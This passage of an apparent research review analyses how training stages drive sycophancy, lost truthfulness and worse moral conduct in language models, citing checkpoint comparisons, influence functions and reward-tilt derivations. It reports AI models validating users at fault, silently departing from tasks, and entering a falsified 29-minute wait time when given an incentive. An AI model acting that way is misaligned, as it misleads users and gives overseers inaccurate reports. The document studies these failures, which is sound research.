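| Siding with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Validating users judged to be at fault | SmolLM3 | 14.4 | 62.0 | 52.1 | 52.7 |
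| | OLMo 3 | 19.6 | 73.9 | 87.5 | 82.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 18.0 | 58.9 | 51.1 | 52.7 |
| Clearing both sides of a dispute | SmolLM3 | 0.1 | 71.0 | 47.0 | 60.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 98.6 | 81.1 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 76.3 | 97.5 | 99.4 | 99.7 |

The base column is a poor starting point for the ethical measures. When Yang and colleagues asked for a bare verdict on posters whom the forum had blamed, the OLMo 3 base model cleared 99.7% of them and the SmolLM3 base model cleared 0.2%. They conclude that these models were repeating one label whatever the post said, which is the same problem as a habit of saying "yes". SFT lowered OLMo 3's clearance rate by 11 points and raised SmolLM3's by 81, but neither change is good evidence about moral judgment. The base models' validation scores are also unreliable, because only 15% to 45% of their replies to blamed posters were coherent and relevant. Part of the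 jump at SFT comes from models learning to give advice in conversation at all.

Comparing models after SFT with the same models after preference optimization is fairer, and it shows no consistent direction of change. Validation of users at fault fell by about 10 points in SmolLM3 and 8 in Tülu 3, but rose by almost 14 in OLMo 3. Across all three benchmarks, preference optimization raised the average score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Even the lowest validation rate after SFT, 58.9%, was far above the 6.7% rate for people answering the same posts.

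Averages can also hide a change in the kind of sycophancy. At the DPO stage, OLMo 3 comforted blamed posters more often, and its share of indirect replies rose from 65.4% to 83.8%. But the share of replies that accepted the posters' assumptions fell from 87.7% to 70.3%.

The verdict scores need a similar check. SmolLM3 cleared both sides in 47.0% of disputes, down from 71.0%, but it also withheld verdicts more often, which lowers the score. On posts from people at fault, missing verdicts rose from 10.9% to 17.4%. Excluding these, the share of posters it cleared still fell from 92% to 66%, so the improvement is probably real. Tülu 3's result is harder to interpret. It cleared both sides 99.7% of the time, so it may have learned to please, or it may have settled on a single label.

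Yang and colleagues summarize the role of SFT by dividing the score after SFT by the score after preference optimization. For opinions, this exaggerates SFT's contribution because even a neutral model scores 50%. Tülu 3's ratio is 92%, but its score was already 72.1% before SFT, so SFT supplied only 64% of the increase from there to the end of DPO. In OLMo 3, more than half of the total increase came from RLVR. This counts against an explanation based on rater approval if automatic checks were the only reward at that stage.

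The researchers also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. In each finished model, they found a direction in the activations that separates answers that agree with the user from answers that disagree. Steering along this direction made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic but had little effect on OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each training example activated the direction. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, but SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT data.

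This score may not measure sycophancy. The highest-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 contain mathematical word problems about invented people, such as Mr. Johnson, who takes his children to the pool. The problems are cheerful and personal, but they don't flatter anyone. The average score is also the wrong measure for judging DPO, which learns from the difference between winning and losing responses. In all three families the winning responses scored higher, so the preference data did favour the direction, even if SFT supplied more of it in total.

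Raters' approval may also influence a model during SFT. Larger models that had already gone through preference optimization wrote a sizable part of the SFT data in these families, so a small model that imitates them can pick up the behavior raters rewarded in them. In the older experiments with HH data, a separate SFT run on the losing responses would show how much raters' choices mattered at that stage. If truthfulness fell as far as it did with the winning responses, the cause would be imitation of such assistants in general. If it fell less, raters' choices would be causing some of the decline before PPO or DPO began.

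### Knowledge, confidence and faithfulness

Preference optimization has a better record on tests of ordinary knowledge than on TruthfulQA. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) counted the supported claims in answers from OLMo 3 7B. The DPO checkpoint made more supported claims than the SFT checkpoint and refused more often. RLVR then raised the share of claims that were supported.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, reached a similar result with LLaMA-7B. They started from one SFT checkpoint and trained separate versions with PPO, DPO and other methods. Factual scores were similar on prompts like those in the training data. On unfamiliar tasks, DPO and KTO (a related method that learns from responses labelled good or bad) did best, and the SFT model generalized worst. But their AI judge counted completeness as part of factuality, and DPO models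 tended to write long answers. Answering fully is a different skill from resisting a popular misconception, so this result is compatible with the fall in TruthfulQA scores.

Training can also make a model more accurate while making it too confident in its wrong answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested successive checkpoints, including those of a Mistral-7B model trained with SFT and then DPO, on 22,267 trivia questions. The models' probabilities became more concentrated at every stage, and the paper reports that SFT, DPO and RLVR all amplify confident errors. This overconfidence therefore begins with imitation in SFT and continues through later training, including RLVR, which rewards correct answers.

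DPO has a larger effect on failures in which the model departs from a task without telling the user. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measured this as a gap in task faithfulness. In Tülu 3 8B, the gap grew from 6.3 points after SFT to 26.1 after DPO. In a controlled run without safety data, SFT still contributed 8.7 points, about 43% of the total, and DPO added 11.5. RLVR did not close the gap in any model family tested.

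DPO may not make every kind of reporting less faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) scored models' explanations of their own behaviour by how much they help someone predict what the model will do. In OLMo 3, the scores rose during post-training, except in the SFT step that creates the Instruct version, where they fell. A model could therefore become better at explaining its answers in the same stage that it becomes more likely to depart from instructions without saying so.

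### Judging an act and carrying it out

A model's moral conduct can change without any loss of moral judgment. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) put models in the same situation twice, once as an observer and once as the person acting. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. A bonus for getting below 30 would pay for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked which option Dana should choose, OLMo 3 consistently favoured recording 38 minutes. When the prompt put OLMo 3 in Dana's place, the model entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 trials.

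Each scenario has a twin in which the incentive is missing. Let $p_D$ be the probability that the model gives to the violating option when acting, and $p_J$ the probability it gives to the same option when judging. The part of the gap that comes from the incentive is

$$E = (p_D - p_J) - (p_D^{\text{twin}} - p_J^{\text{twin}})$$

In OLMo 3, $E$ already averaged 0.015 over 586 scenarios after SFT. DPO did not increase it, and reinforcement learning increased it slightly at most. So the preference stage did not make the model noticeably easier to tempt.

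DPO did change how the model acted when nothing was at stake. The second bracket in the formula, which measures the actor's lean towards the violating option without the incentive, rose from 0.021 after SFT to 0.033 after DPO and 0.039 after reinforcement learning. Later training also tends to make all of a model's probabilities more extreme, which could inflate this lean. The increase at DPO remained after correcting for this, but the increase at reinforcement learning did not. Reblitz-Richardson found a similar increase of 0.017 at the DPO stage of Tülu 3. These shifts of one to two percentage points are small compared with the shift of about 50 points in the gap when the operator's instructions ordered OLMo 3 to take the violating option.

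Whether an incentive had any effect depended on how developers had trained the model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an $E$ of 0.028, while Tülu 3, which starts from the same base model, had 0.001. Tülu 3 already showed no detectable effect after SFT, so the difference arose early in its training. The two recipes differ in data, method and format, so this comparison cannot isolate which part is responsible.

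The scenarios include both dishonest and harmful violations, which allows a rough comparison of the two within one model. Among scenarios selected because they tempted OLMo 3, the model usually acted against its own judgment in 22% of the 41 about honest reporting and 22% of the 18 about harm to a third party. These samples are so small that the true rates could be far apart. A finer measure put the effect of the incentive at 0.08 for honesty and −0.01 for harm, also with wide margins of error.

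Asking OLMo 3 and Llama-3.1 to reason about the stakes before acting moved both back towards their own judgment. This suggests that they still had access to that judgment but did not apply it when they answered immediately. But reasoning mainly pushed the models towards the stated rule. In a separate set of scenarios, where following a written approval procedure would allow harm to someone absent, reasoning made both models less likely to break the procedure to prevent that harm.

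Preference optimization can also improve conduct substantially when the training data targets it. Janiak and colleagues tested how often different versions of LLaMA-7B answered harmful requests. On one unfamiliar set, the SFT model answered 58.1%, compared with 11.0% after DPO and 17.9% after PPO. On another, the rate fell from 91.3% to 2.4% and 2.0%, respectively. But the preference stage included safety comparisons, while the SFT data contained only ordinary instructions, so the improvement may come more from the new examples than from the switch to preference optimization. Separating the two would require an SFT stage with the same safety examples.

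### What belongs to imitation and what to preference

Judging by when the changes appear, imitation training accounts for most of the drop in TruthfulQA scores, most of the rise in agreement with stereotypes, and most of the validation of users who are at fault. Preference optimization is more clearly responsible for other declines: the model leaks more private details, departs from tasks more often without saying so, and leans slightly further towards options it judges to be wrong. These declines could all happen without the model knowing less or having worse moral judgment.

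Dividing failures by the training stage at which they grow most does not separate honesty failures from ethical ones. Silently departing from a task is an honesty failure, flattering someone who behaved badly is partly an ethical one, and the two grow most at different stages. Checking whether the preference stage moves both kinds of failure in the same direction within one model would test for a common cause more directly.

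Preference training moved both failures in the same direction in each of the three model families that Yang and colleagues tested. SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 became less likely to abandon correct answers and less likely to validate users at fault, while OLMo 3 became more likely to do both. A shared cause in the preference data would produce this pattern, but if the directions were random and unrelated, they would still match in all three families one time in eight. OLMo 3's increase in abandoned answers also came entirely from mathematics, where the rate rose from 46.9% to 53.5%. On medical questions it fell from 86.7% to 82.2%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moved the two failures in opposite directions in every family. Models abandoned fewer correct answers than their base versions had, while their validation of users at fault rose by more than 40 percentage points.

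## What the preference data rewards

Comparing checkpoints shows when a model changed, but not which training examples changed it. The HH data that Li and colleagues used is a good place to look for examples that cause both kinds of failure, because Anthropic collected it in two parts and gave raters different instructions for each.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers talk with a language model that usually offered two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, the workers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response, so training treated the other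 response as the preferred one.

| Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A prompted language model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with an early reward model picking the best of several responses | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models already trained on human feedback | 22,000 | None |

Li and colleagues' comparisons came from the first two rows, where helpfulness comparisons outnumber harmlessness comparisons by more than two to one.

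Bai and colleagues told raters that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. But the researchers did not expect raters to do much fact-checking, and raters often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. In the harmlessness task, raters judged only which response was more harmful, so a falsehood counted against a response only if it seemed harmful.

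The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons reward partly opposite behaviour. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. The helpfulness comparisons may therefore encourage both overconfident answers and compliance with harmful requests, while the harmlessness comparisons correct only the compliance. If so, a model trained on both sets would become less honest without behaving worse, even though the helpfulness comparisons alone would worsen both its honesty and its conduct.

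One way to test this is to leave out part of the data. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes models trained on the helpfulness comparisons alone and models trained on the harmlessness comparisons as well. The models trained on both were significantly more harmless. If both kinds of model turned out to be equally untruthful, the helpfulness comparisons would be the likely source of both the dishonesty and the harmful compliance.

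However, the HH data does not always make models less truthful. Preference training on the first two rows of the table raised the TruthfulQA scores of Bai and colleagues' larger models, and the gain grew with model size. Most of the accuracy loss in Li and colleagues' models came when they were first trained to imitate the winning responses, a step that Bai and colleagues left out. Their largest model also had 52 billion parameters, while Li and colleagues' models had about 7 billion. So the decline depends on the method or model size as well as on what the examples contain.

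### Estimating what each example contributed

The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to delete it, retrain the model and repeat the test. Doing this 100,000 times is impractical, so Li and colleagues used influence functions. These estimate how the loss on a test example $z'_j$ would change if a training example $z_i$ counted slightly more:

$$\mathcal{I}(z_i,z'_j) = -\,t_j^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

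$g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example, $t_j$ is the gradient of the loss on the test example, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Giving $z_i$ more weight moves the trained weights in the direction $-H^{-1}g_i$. Multiplying this movement by $t_j$ gives the expected change in the test loss. A positive influence means the training example makes the test response less likely.

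The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it far too large to invert for a model with billions of weights. Li and colleagues therefore used an approximation called DataInf. If $g_{i,l}$ is the gradient of training example $i$ in layer $l$, and $v_l$ is the average gradient of the test examples in that layer, then

$$\mathcal{I}'(z_i)=\sum_{l}\frac{A_{i,l}-v_l\cdot g_{i,l}}{\lambda_l}, \qquad A_{i,l}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\frac{(v_l\cdot g_{j,l})(g_{j,l}\cdot g_{i,l})}{\lambda_l+\lVert g_{j,l}\rVert^2}$$

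DataInf treats the layers separately and builds an approximate Hessian from the training gradients, plus a small constant $\lambda_l$ that makes it invertible. It then replaces the inverse of an average with an average of inverses, each with a simple formula. The term $v_l\cdot g_{i,l}$ compares the example's gradient directly with the test gradient. If the two point the same way, this term makes the influence negative, because more weight on the example would lower the test loss. The term $A_{i,l}$, an average over all $n$ training examples, corrects for directions that are common among their gradients.

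The loss depends on the training stage:

- For SFT, it is the average negative log-probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the winning response.
- For PPO, it is the loss that trains the reward model. The scores therefore describe how an example shaped the reward model, and only indirectly how it changed the language model.
- For DPO, it is the DPO loss on a single comparison, which depends directly on the language model's probabilities.

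The test examples pair the model's benchmark answers from before and after the training stage. The scores therefore explain any change in the answers, including a new format or a habit of saying "yes", whether or not the model became less truthful or ethical. The paper's definition also puts the earlier answer in the winner's place, but its interpretation of the scores requires the later answer to be the winner. Taken literally, the definition would reverse the sign of the scores.

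Li and colleagues divide each influence by the largest absolute influence in the dataset and change the sign. The result, $c_i=-\mathcal{I}'(z_i)/\max_j|\mathcal{I}'(z_j)|$, lies between −1 and 1. A positive score means the example pushed the model in the direction it moved on that benchmark, for better or worse.

They also average these scores for each model, stage and benchmark, but the average is a poor measure of how much the data mattered. If 100 examples all have the same positive contribution, the average is 1. If one then becomes ten times as influential and the others don't change, the average falls to 0.109, even though total influence has risen. For truthfulness in Pythia-6.9B at the SFT stage, the average was only 0.021. Li and colleagues take such low values as a sign that a few examples drove most of the change, but positive and negative contributions that cancel out would also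 give an average near zero.

To check the method, they picked comparisons that they expected to damage each quality, and the scores mostly matched their intuition. The ethics comparison had negative scores, which meant that it worked against the improvement on that benchmark, as expected. Because they chose each comparison for the one quality it seemed likely to damage, this check cannot show how often a comparison damages two qualities.

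### Testing whether the harmful examples overlap

The scores could help answer whether both failures come from the same examples, but Li and colleagues do not report this test. It would compare each example's truthfulness and ethics scores across the whole dataset. Because the model's truthfulness fell during training while its ethics performance rose, an example that damaged both would have a positive truthfulness score and a negative ethics score. Shared damage would therefore appear as a negative correlation. Reversing the ethics scores makes a positive value mean damage in both cases.

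Researchers could then correlate the two sets of scores, or count how many of the 1,000 most damaging examples for truthfulness are also among the 1,000 most damaging for ethics. In a dataset of 100,000, chance would produce an overlap of about 10. The overlap would probably be larger if some examples, such as those with unusually large gradients, strongly affect every benchmark. Repeating the analysis with an unrelated test, such as arithmetic, would show how much overlap is normal.

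The correlation should also be calculated separately within the helpfulness and harmlessness parts. Suppose that every helpfulness comparison slightly damages both qualities and no harmlessness comparison damages either. The scores would correlate across the whole dataset, but no particular examples within either part would be responsible. Noise, by contrast, makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If half of the variation in each set of scores were random error, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.4.

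Even a strong correlation would be weaker evidence than retraining. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are "post-hoc", meaning that they describe small changes to a finished model and rest on the assumption that influential examples stay influential throughout training. The effects of examples also don't add up. If 500 comparisons train the same behavior, deleting all of them changes a great deal, even if deleting one changes almost nothing.

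The approximations add further uncertainty. To use DataInf, Li and colleagues compressed the changes in each layer's weights into much simpler matrices (of rank 4), which discards some of what the model learned. They also justify the method on the grounds that their loss functions are convex, meaning that every local minimum is also a global minimum. The losses may be convex as functions of the model's outputs, but they aren't convex as functions of a neural network's weights.

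To test whether the same preference data contributes to both kinds of failure, researchers could delete the examples that most damage truthfulness, train a new model on the rest, and measure its truthfulness and ethics. They would also need to train a control model after deleting the same number of random examples from the same parts of the data. If only the targeted deletion improved both scores, the case for a shared cause in the data would be much stronger.

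### Which features win comparisons

Researchers can also look for a shared cause in what winning responses have in common. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used logistic regression to predict raters' choices in the helpfulness part of HH from features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. With the other features held constant, raters somewhat preferred responses that matched the user's beliefs, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to win.

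The preferences for truthfulness and agreement conflict only when the user is wrong. Suppose truthfulness adds 0.3 to a response's score and agreement adds 0.2. If the user is right, a response that confirms the user's belief gets both increases and is preferred to a false correction 62% of the time. If the user is wrong, a response that agrees gets only the 0.2, while a true correction gets only the 0.3, so the false agreement is preferred 47.5% of the time. Agreement raises a response's score in both cases, but in this example it doesn't raise it enough for a false answer to be preferred more often than a true one.

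*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined this distinction by accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. It covered HH, Chatbot Arena (now LMArena, a website where users vote between two models' responses) and Community Alignment, whose raters choose among responses written to reflect diverse values. Winning responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This makes it less likely that raters reward flattery everywhere, but raters may still reward it in some kinds of conversation. Researchers should look for false agreement and undeserved moral approval together in those conversations.

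Both of these analyses started with features researchers had chosen in advance. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to find them. The autoencoder represented the difference between two responses using 32 possible features, about four of which were active in a typical comparison. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how the feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length.

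In HH, expressing uncertainty or deflecting a question lowered the win rate by 14 percentage points, as did engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing. The first preference could make a model less honest by making it overconfident, while the second should improve its conduct.

In the LMArena data, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and found correct refusals of toxic requests losing to responses that were often unsafe. A general dislike of non-answers could encourage both harmful compliance and bluffing, because "I can't help with that" and "I don't know" are both disappointing replies. HH raters seem to have disliked non-answers too, but they made an exception for harmful requests. Honesty failures and ethical failures may therefore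 share a cause in one dataset but not in another.

Movva and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the missing retraining test. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, then retrained a reward model with 3 billion parameters. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). Performance on the other questions, which include factual ones, did not change significantly. This suggests that relabelling can reduce a reward model's preference for harmful responses without making it better or worse at recognizing facts.

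This evidence is limited because Movva and colleagues tested a reward model, not an assistant trained with it, and because a dislike of refusals is only one possible source of bad conduct. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers before looking for features, because their method is unlikely to detect whether a response is correct. The evidence can therefore show that raters dislike uncertainty, but not that they prefer falsehoods.

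### Style as a possible common cause

Raters may also reward style, which has little to do with truth or harm. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied how far preference training works through style. They froze Google's Gemma 2 model in two sizes and trained a small adapter that could only strengthen or weaken labelled features inside the model. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by an AI model. After training, they switched off the adapter's changes to one group of features at a time. The table shows the resulting preference loss, where lower means a better fit to the ratings.

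| Adapter changes switched off | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Ethics, safety and honesty features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style and formatting features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both groups | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| All (the original model) | 6.99 | 6.09 |

In the smaller model, switching off style features undid 58% of the improvement in the loss, compared with 1% for the ethics, safety and honesty features. In the larger model, the figures were 21% and 6%. When Ferrao and colleagues divided each effect by the number of features in the group, a style feature had about 37 times the effect of an ethics, safety or honesty feature in the smaller model and nearly 6 times the effect in the larger one.

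If polished formatting wins comparisons, training can favour well-presented falsehoods and harmful advice without rewarding falsehood or harm as such. Style would then be a shared cause of honesty and ethical failures. The experiment does not test this directly, because it combines ethics, safety and honesty in a single group and measures training loss instead of the two failures. The adapter also had unusual effects on the larger model, reducing its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 76% to zero while raising its TruthfulQA score from 61.0% to 62.1%.

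Some evidence suggests that a reward model can score ethics as a separate quality. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), Zhang, Shi and colleagues built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of readable features. One feature responded to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect, and it raised a response's score. Changing the weights of safety-related features substantially changed the rewards on the targeted data but had little effect on other data. A similar experiment with separate honesty features would show whether the rewards for honesty and ethics can change independently.

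### Inconsistent and distressed raters

Rater errors could also produce both failures, especially if the same people overlook falsehoods and excuse harm. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of HH comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Bai and colleagues had selected workers mainly for the quality of their writing, and did not filter them by how well their choices matched anyone else's.

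*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that some raters contradict themselves. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another saw two similar requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and rated the harm of one at 100 and the other at 0. When people rated pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of their ratings differed by more than 30 points, though this figure is from only three pairs.

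Ghafouri and colleagues found that such errors leaned in one direction, whereas random errors might cancel out. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. The researchers measured each person's inconsistency by comparing the variation in their ratings within a topic, such as privacy, with the variation in random groups of their ratings. People with above-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13.19 points lower on average. The paper reports that removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Its appendix gives counts instead of a percentage. In simulated panels of five, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent raters voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent raters did.

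The inconsistency measure may not always detect unreliable judgment. Prompts about privacy can range from harmless to dangerous, so a careful rater who distinguishes them will give varied ratings. Someone who rates them all near 100 will look more consistent and stricter. This could produce part of the link between inconsistency and leniency even if both raters were equally careful. Raters also judged single prompts rather than choosing between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

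Even if raters contradict themselves only occasionally, shared working conditions could push their errors in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that long exposure to distressing material makes raters favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional reassurance. If a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from raters in this state, and it raises their chance of choosing such a response by $\delta$, the overall chance rises by $f\delta$. With $f=0.20$ and $\delta=0.15$, an even choice becomes 53% to 47%, which adds about 0.12 to the difference in reward. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove this shift.

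Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If raters fall into groups of size $n$ and their labels have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, $N$ raters provide about as much information as $N/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 48 independent ones.

These numbers are illustrative, and the paper does not measure the effect in real raters. Among other testable predictions, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect the extra reassurance to appear mainly in conversations about trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all in neutral requests for information. If they are right, distressed raters would contribute more to undeserved moral reassurance than to factual errors, which bears on whether the two failures share a cause. Testing how raters' preferences change with exposure would require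 companies' private records of who rated what, and when.

### Noticing falsehood and noticing harm

A rater who misses a falsehood makes a different mistake from one who notices harm but still prefers the harmful response. No study described here asked the same raters to find both known falsehoods and known harms, so the evidence about which raters detect better is indirect.

In HH, falsehoods seem to have been easy to miss. Bai and colleagues tested their largest reward model on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Its three confident errors all involved honesty. In one, a user asked how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant said it didn't know. In the other, it gave a detailed explanation that put the number of electors at 270, which is the majority needed to win, rather than 538. The reward model strongly preferred the false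 explanation. However, people wrote these test responses, and the reward model had been trained only on model-generated ones, so the difference in style may have contributed to the error.

Harm was often easier to spot than a false claim. HH raters usually voted against responses that engaged with violent or illegal requests. LMArena users could hardly have missed the difference between a refusal and the toxic content they had asked for, so their votes probably reflect what they wanted more than a failure to notice harm. Less obvious harms, such as bad advice about a personal conflict, may be as hard to spot as a false claim, particularly when the rater hears only one side.

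A simple model shows why detection matters. Let $d$ be the chance that a rater notices a flaw and therefore chooses the response without it. If the rater misses the flaw, let $q$ be the chance that the better response wins anyway. The better response then wins with probability

$$P = d + (1-d)\,q$$

Suppose flawed responses look slightly more attractive when raters miss the flaw, so the better response wins only 40% of those comparisons ($q = 0.4$). If raters notice 90% of harmful responses, the better response wins 94% of the time. If they notice 20% of falsehoods, the true answer wins only 52% of the time, and if they notice fewer than one in six, the false answer usually wins. The same preference for confident, detailed responses would then make a model less honest while barely affecting its conduct.

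An experiment could measure $d$ by inserting known falsehoods and known harms into otherwise similar responses, then asking raters to choose a response and point out any flaws. Giving half the raters a reliable fact-checking tool would show how much of the problem comes from raters failing to detect flaws. If raters with the tool stopped rewarding falsehoods but voted the same way on harmful responses, the two failures would need different corrections to the data.

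## How rater approval changes truthfulness and moral conduct

Raters' preferences change a model only through the reward that training optimizes. Shapira and colleagues derived a rule for which behaviours become more common as training optimizes this reward. The rule covers any behaviour that researchers can score, so it applies to both false claims and harmful help.

### When optimization amplifies a behaviour

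Let $g(x,y)$ be the score for a behaviour. For false agreement, $g$ is 1 if the response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. As before, ideal optimization reweights the reference model's responses, but Shapira and colleagues let $\beta$ multiply the reward, so a larger value means stronger optimization:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]$$

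Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The average of $g$ after training is therefore $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting the average before training gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

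The numerator of the middle expression is a covariance, and $Z$ is always positive. So optimization makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour covaries positively with the exponentiated reward among the reference model's responses.

When a response either shows the behaviour or doesn't, the formula becomes a comparison of two groups. Let $p$ be the share of responses that show it before training, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among responses with and without it. Then

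$$\text{change}=\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z},\qquad \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Equivalently, the second equation shows that training multiplies the odds of the behaviour by $m_1/m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the reference model almost never shows the behaviour, so training has little false agreement to amplify in a model that assigns high probability to the correct answer whatever the user believes.

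Reward tilt, a simpler measure, is the difference between the two groups' average rewards. When optimization is weak, the change is about $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the tilt, so it has the same sign as the tilt. Under strong optimization, a few very high rewards can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose half of the responses agree with the user and always earn a reward of 1. Of the corrections, 90% earn 0 and the best 10% earn 5, so corrections average 0.5 and the tilt favours agreement. At $\beta = 0.2$, agreement rises from 50% to 51%. At $\beta = 1$, it falls to 15%, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-reward corrections.

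### From raters' choices to reward tilt

The reward model learns whether to score agreement above correction only from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response, then average over pairs. If the choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for a pair equal the agreeing response's reward minus the correcting response's, so the average over pairs is the average reward advantage of agreement, called the tilt. If raters chose agreement at the same rate in every pair, a tilt of 0.5 would mean they chose it 62% of the time, and a tilt of −1 would mean 27%.

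Raters can also prefer agreement in most comparisons without the reward favoring it on average. For example, agreement might win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth because the agreeing response is absurd. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, so weak optimization would make the model agree slightly less. Measuring the reward is therefore more reliable than counting how often agreement wins.

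Real choices do not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In one constructed case, raters have an average bias of 0.316 towards agreement, but the best-fitting reward model has a tilt of −0.066, which is against agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that the tilt must be positive if the bias exceeds $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed comparisons and all the choice probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With an error of 2 percentage points and $\delta=0.1$, the threshold is 0.22, equivalent to a steady 56% preference for agreement.

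Raters may have this bias because they find agreement kinder to the user, even when they don't share the user's belief. They may also share the belief, in which case the agreeing answer looks correct to them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, which is how Anthropic collected the HH data. This overlap should matter at least as much for moral advice, since someone asking about their own quarrel has a stake in the verdict that a stranger lacks.

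### Measuring the tilt

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with false beliefs, using questions from sets such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer. For example, after a question about whether muscle can turn into fat, the user added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In other prompts, the user challenged an answer the assistant had already given. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. They scored all 128 with three public reward models, which had 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and had been trained on human comparisons.

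Between 30% and 40% of the prompts had a positive tilt, meaning that the reward favored moving away from the truth. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On most prompts, the reward models favored correction. This counts against the strongest version of the argument in *The Polite Liar*, in which DeVilling describes preference training as a reward landscape where "truth carries no gradient".

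That share is uncertain because the two sets of responses differed in more than agreement. Instructions to support the user probably also made the prose warmer and more assertive, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contained no false belief to correct. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of the templates the user suggests the correct answer.

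The next test was whether the tilt predicts what happens under optimization. Shapira and colleagues used best-of-$N$ selection, which draws $N$ responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It obeys a similar rule, with the reward's rank replacing its exponential:

$$\text{change}=N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big)$$

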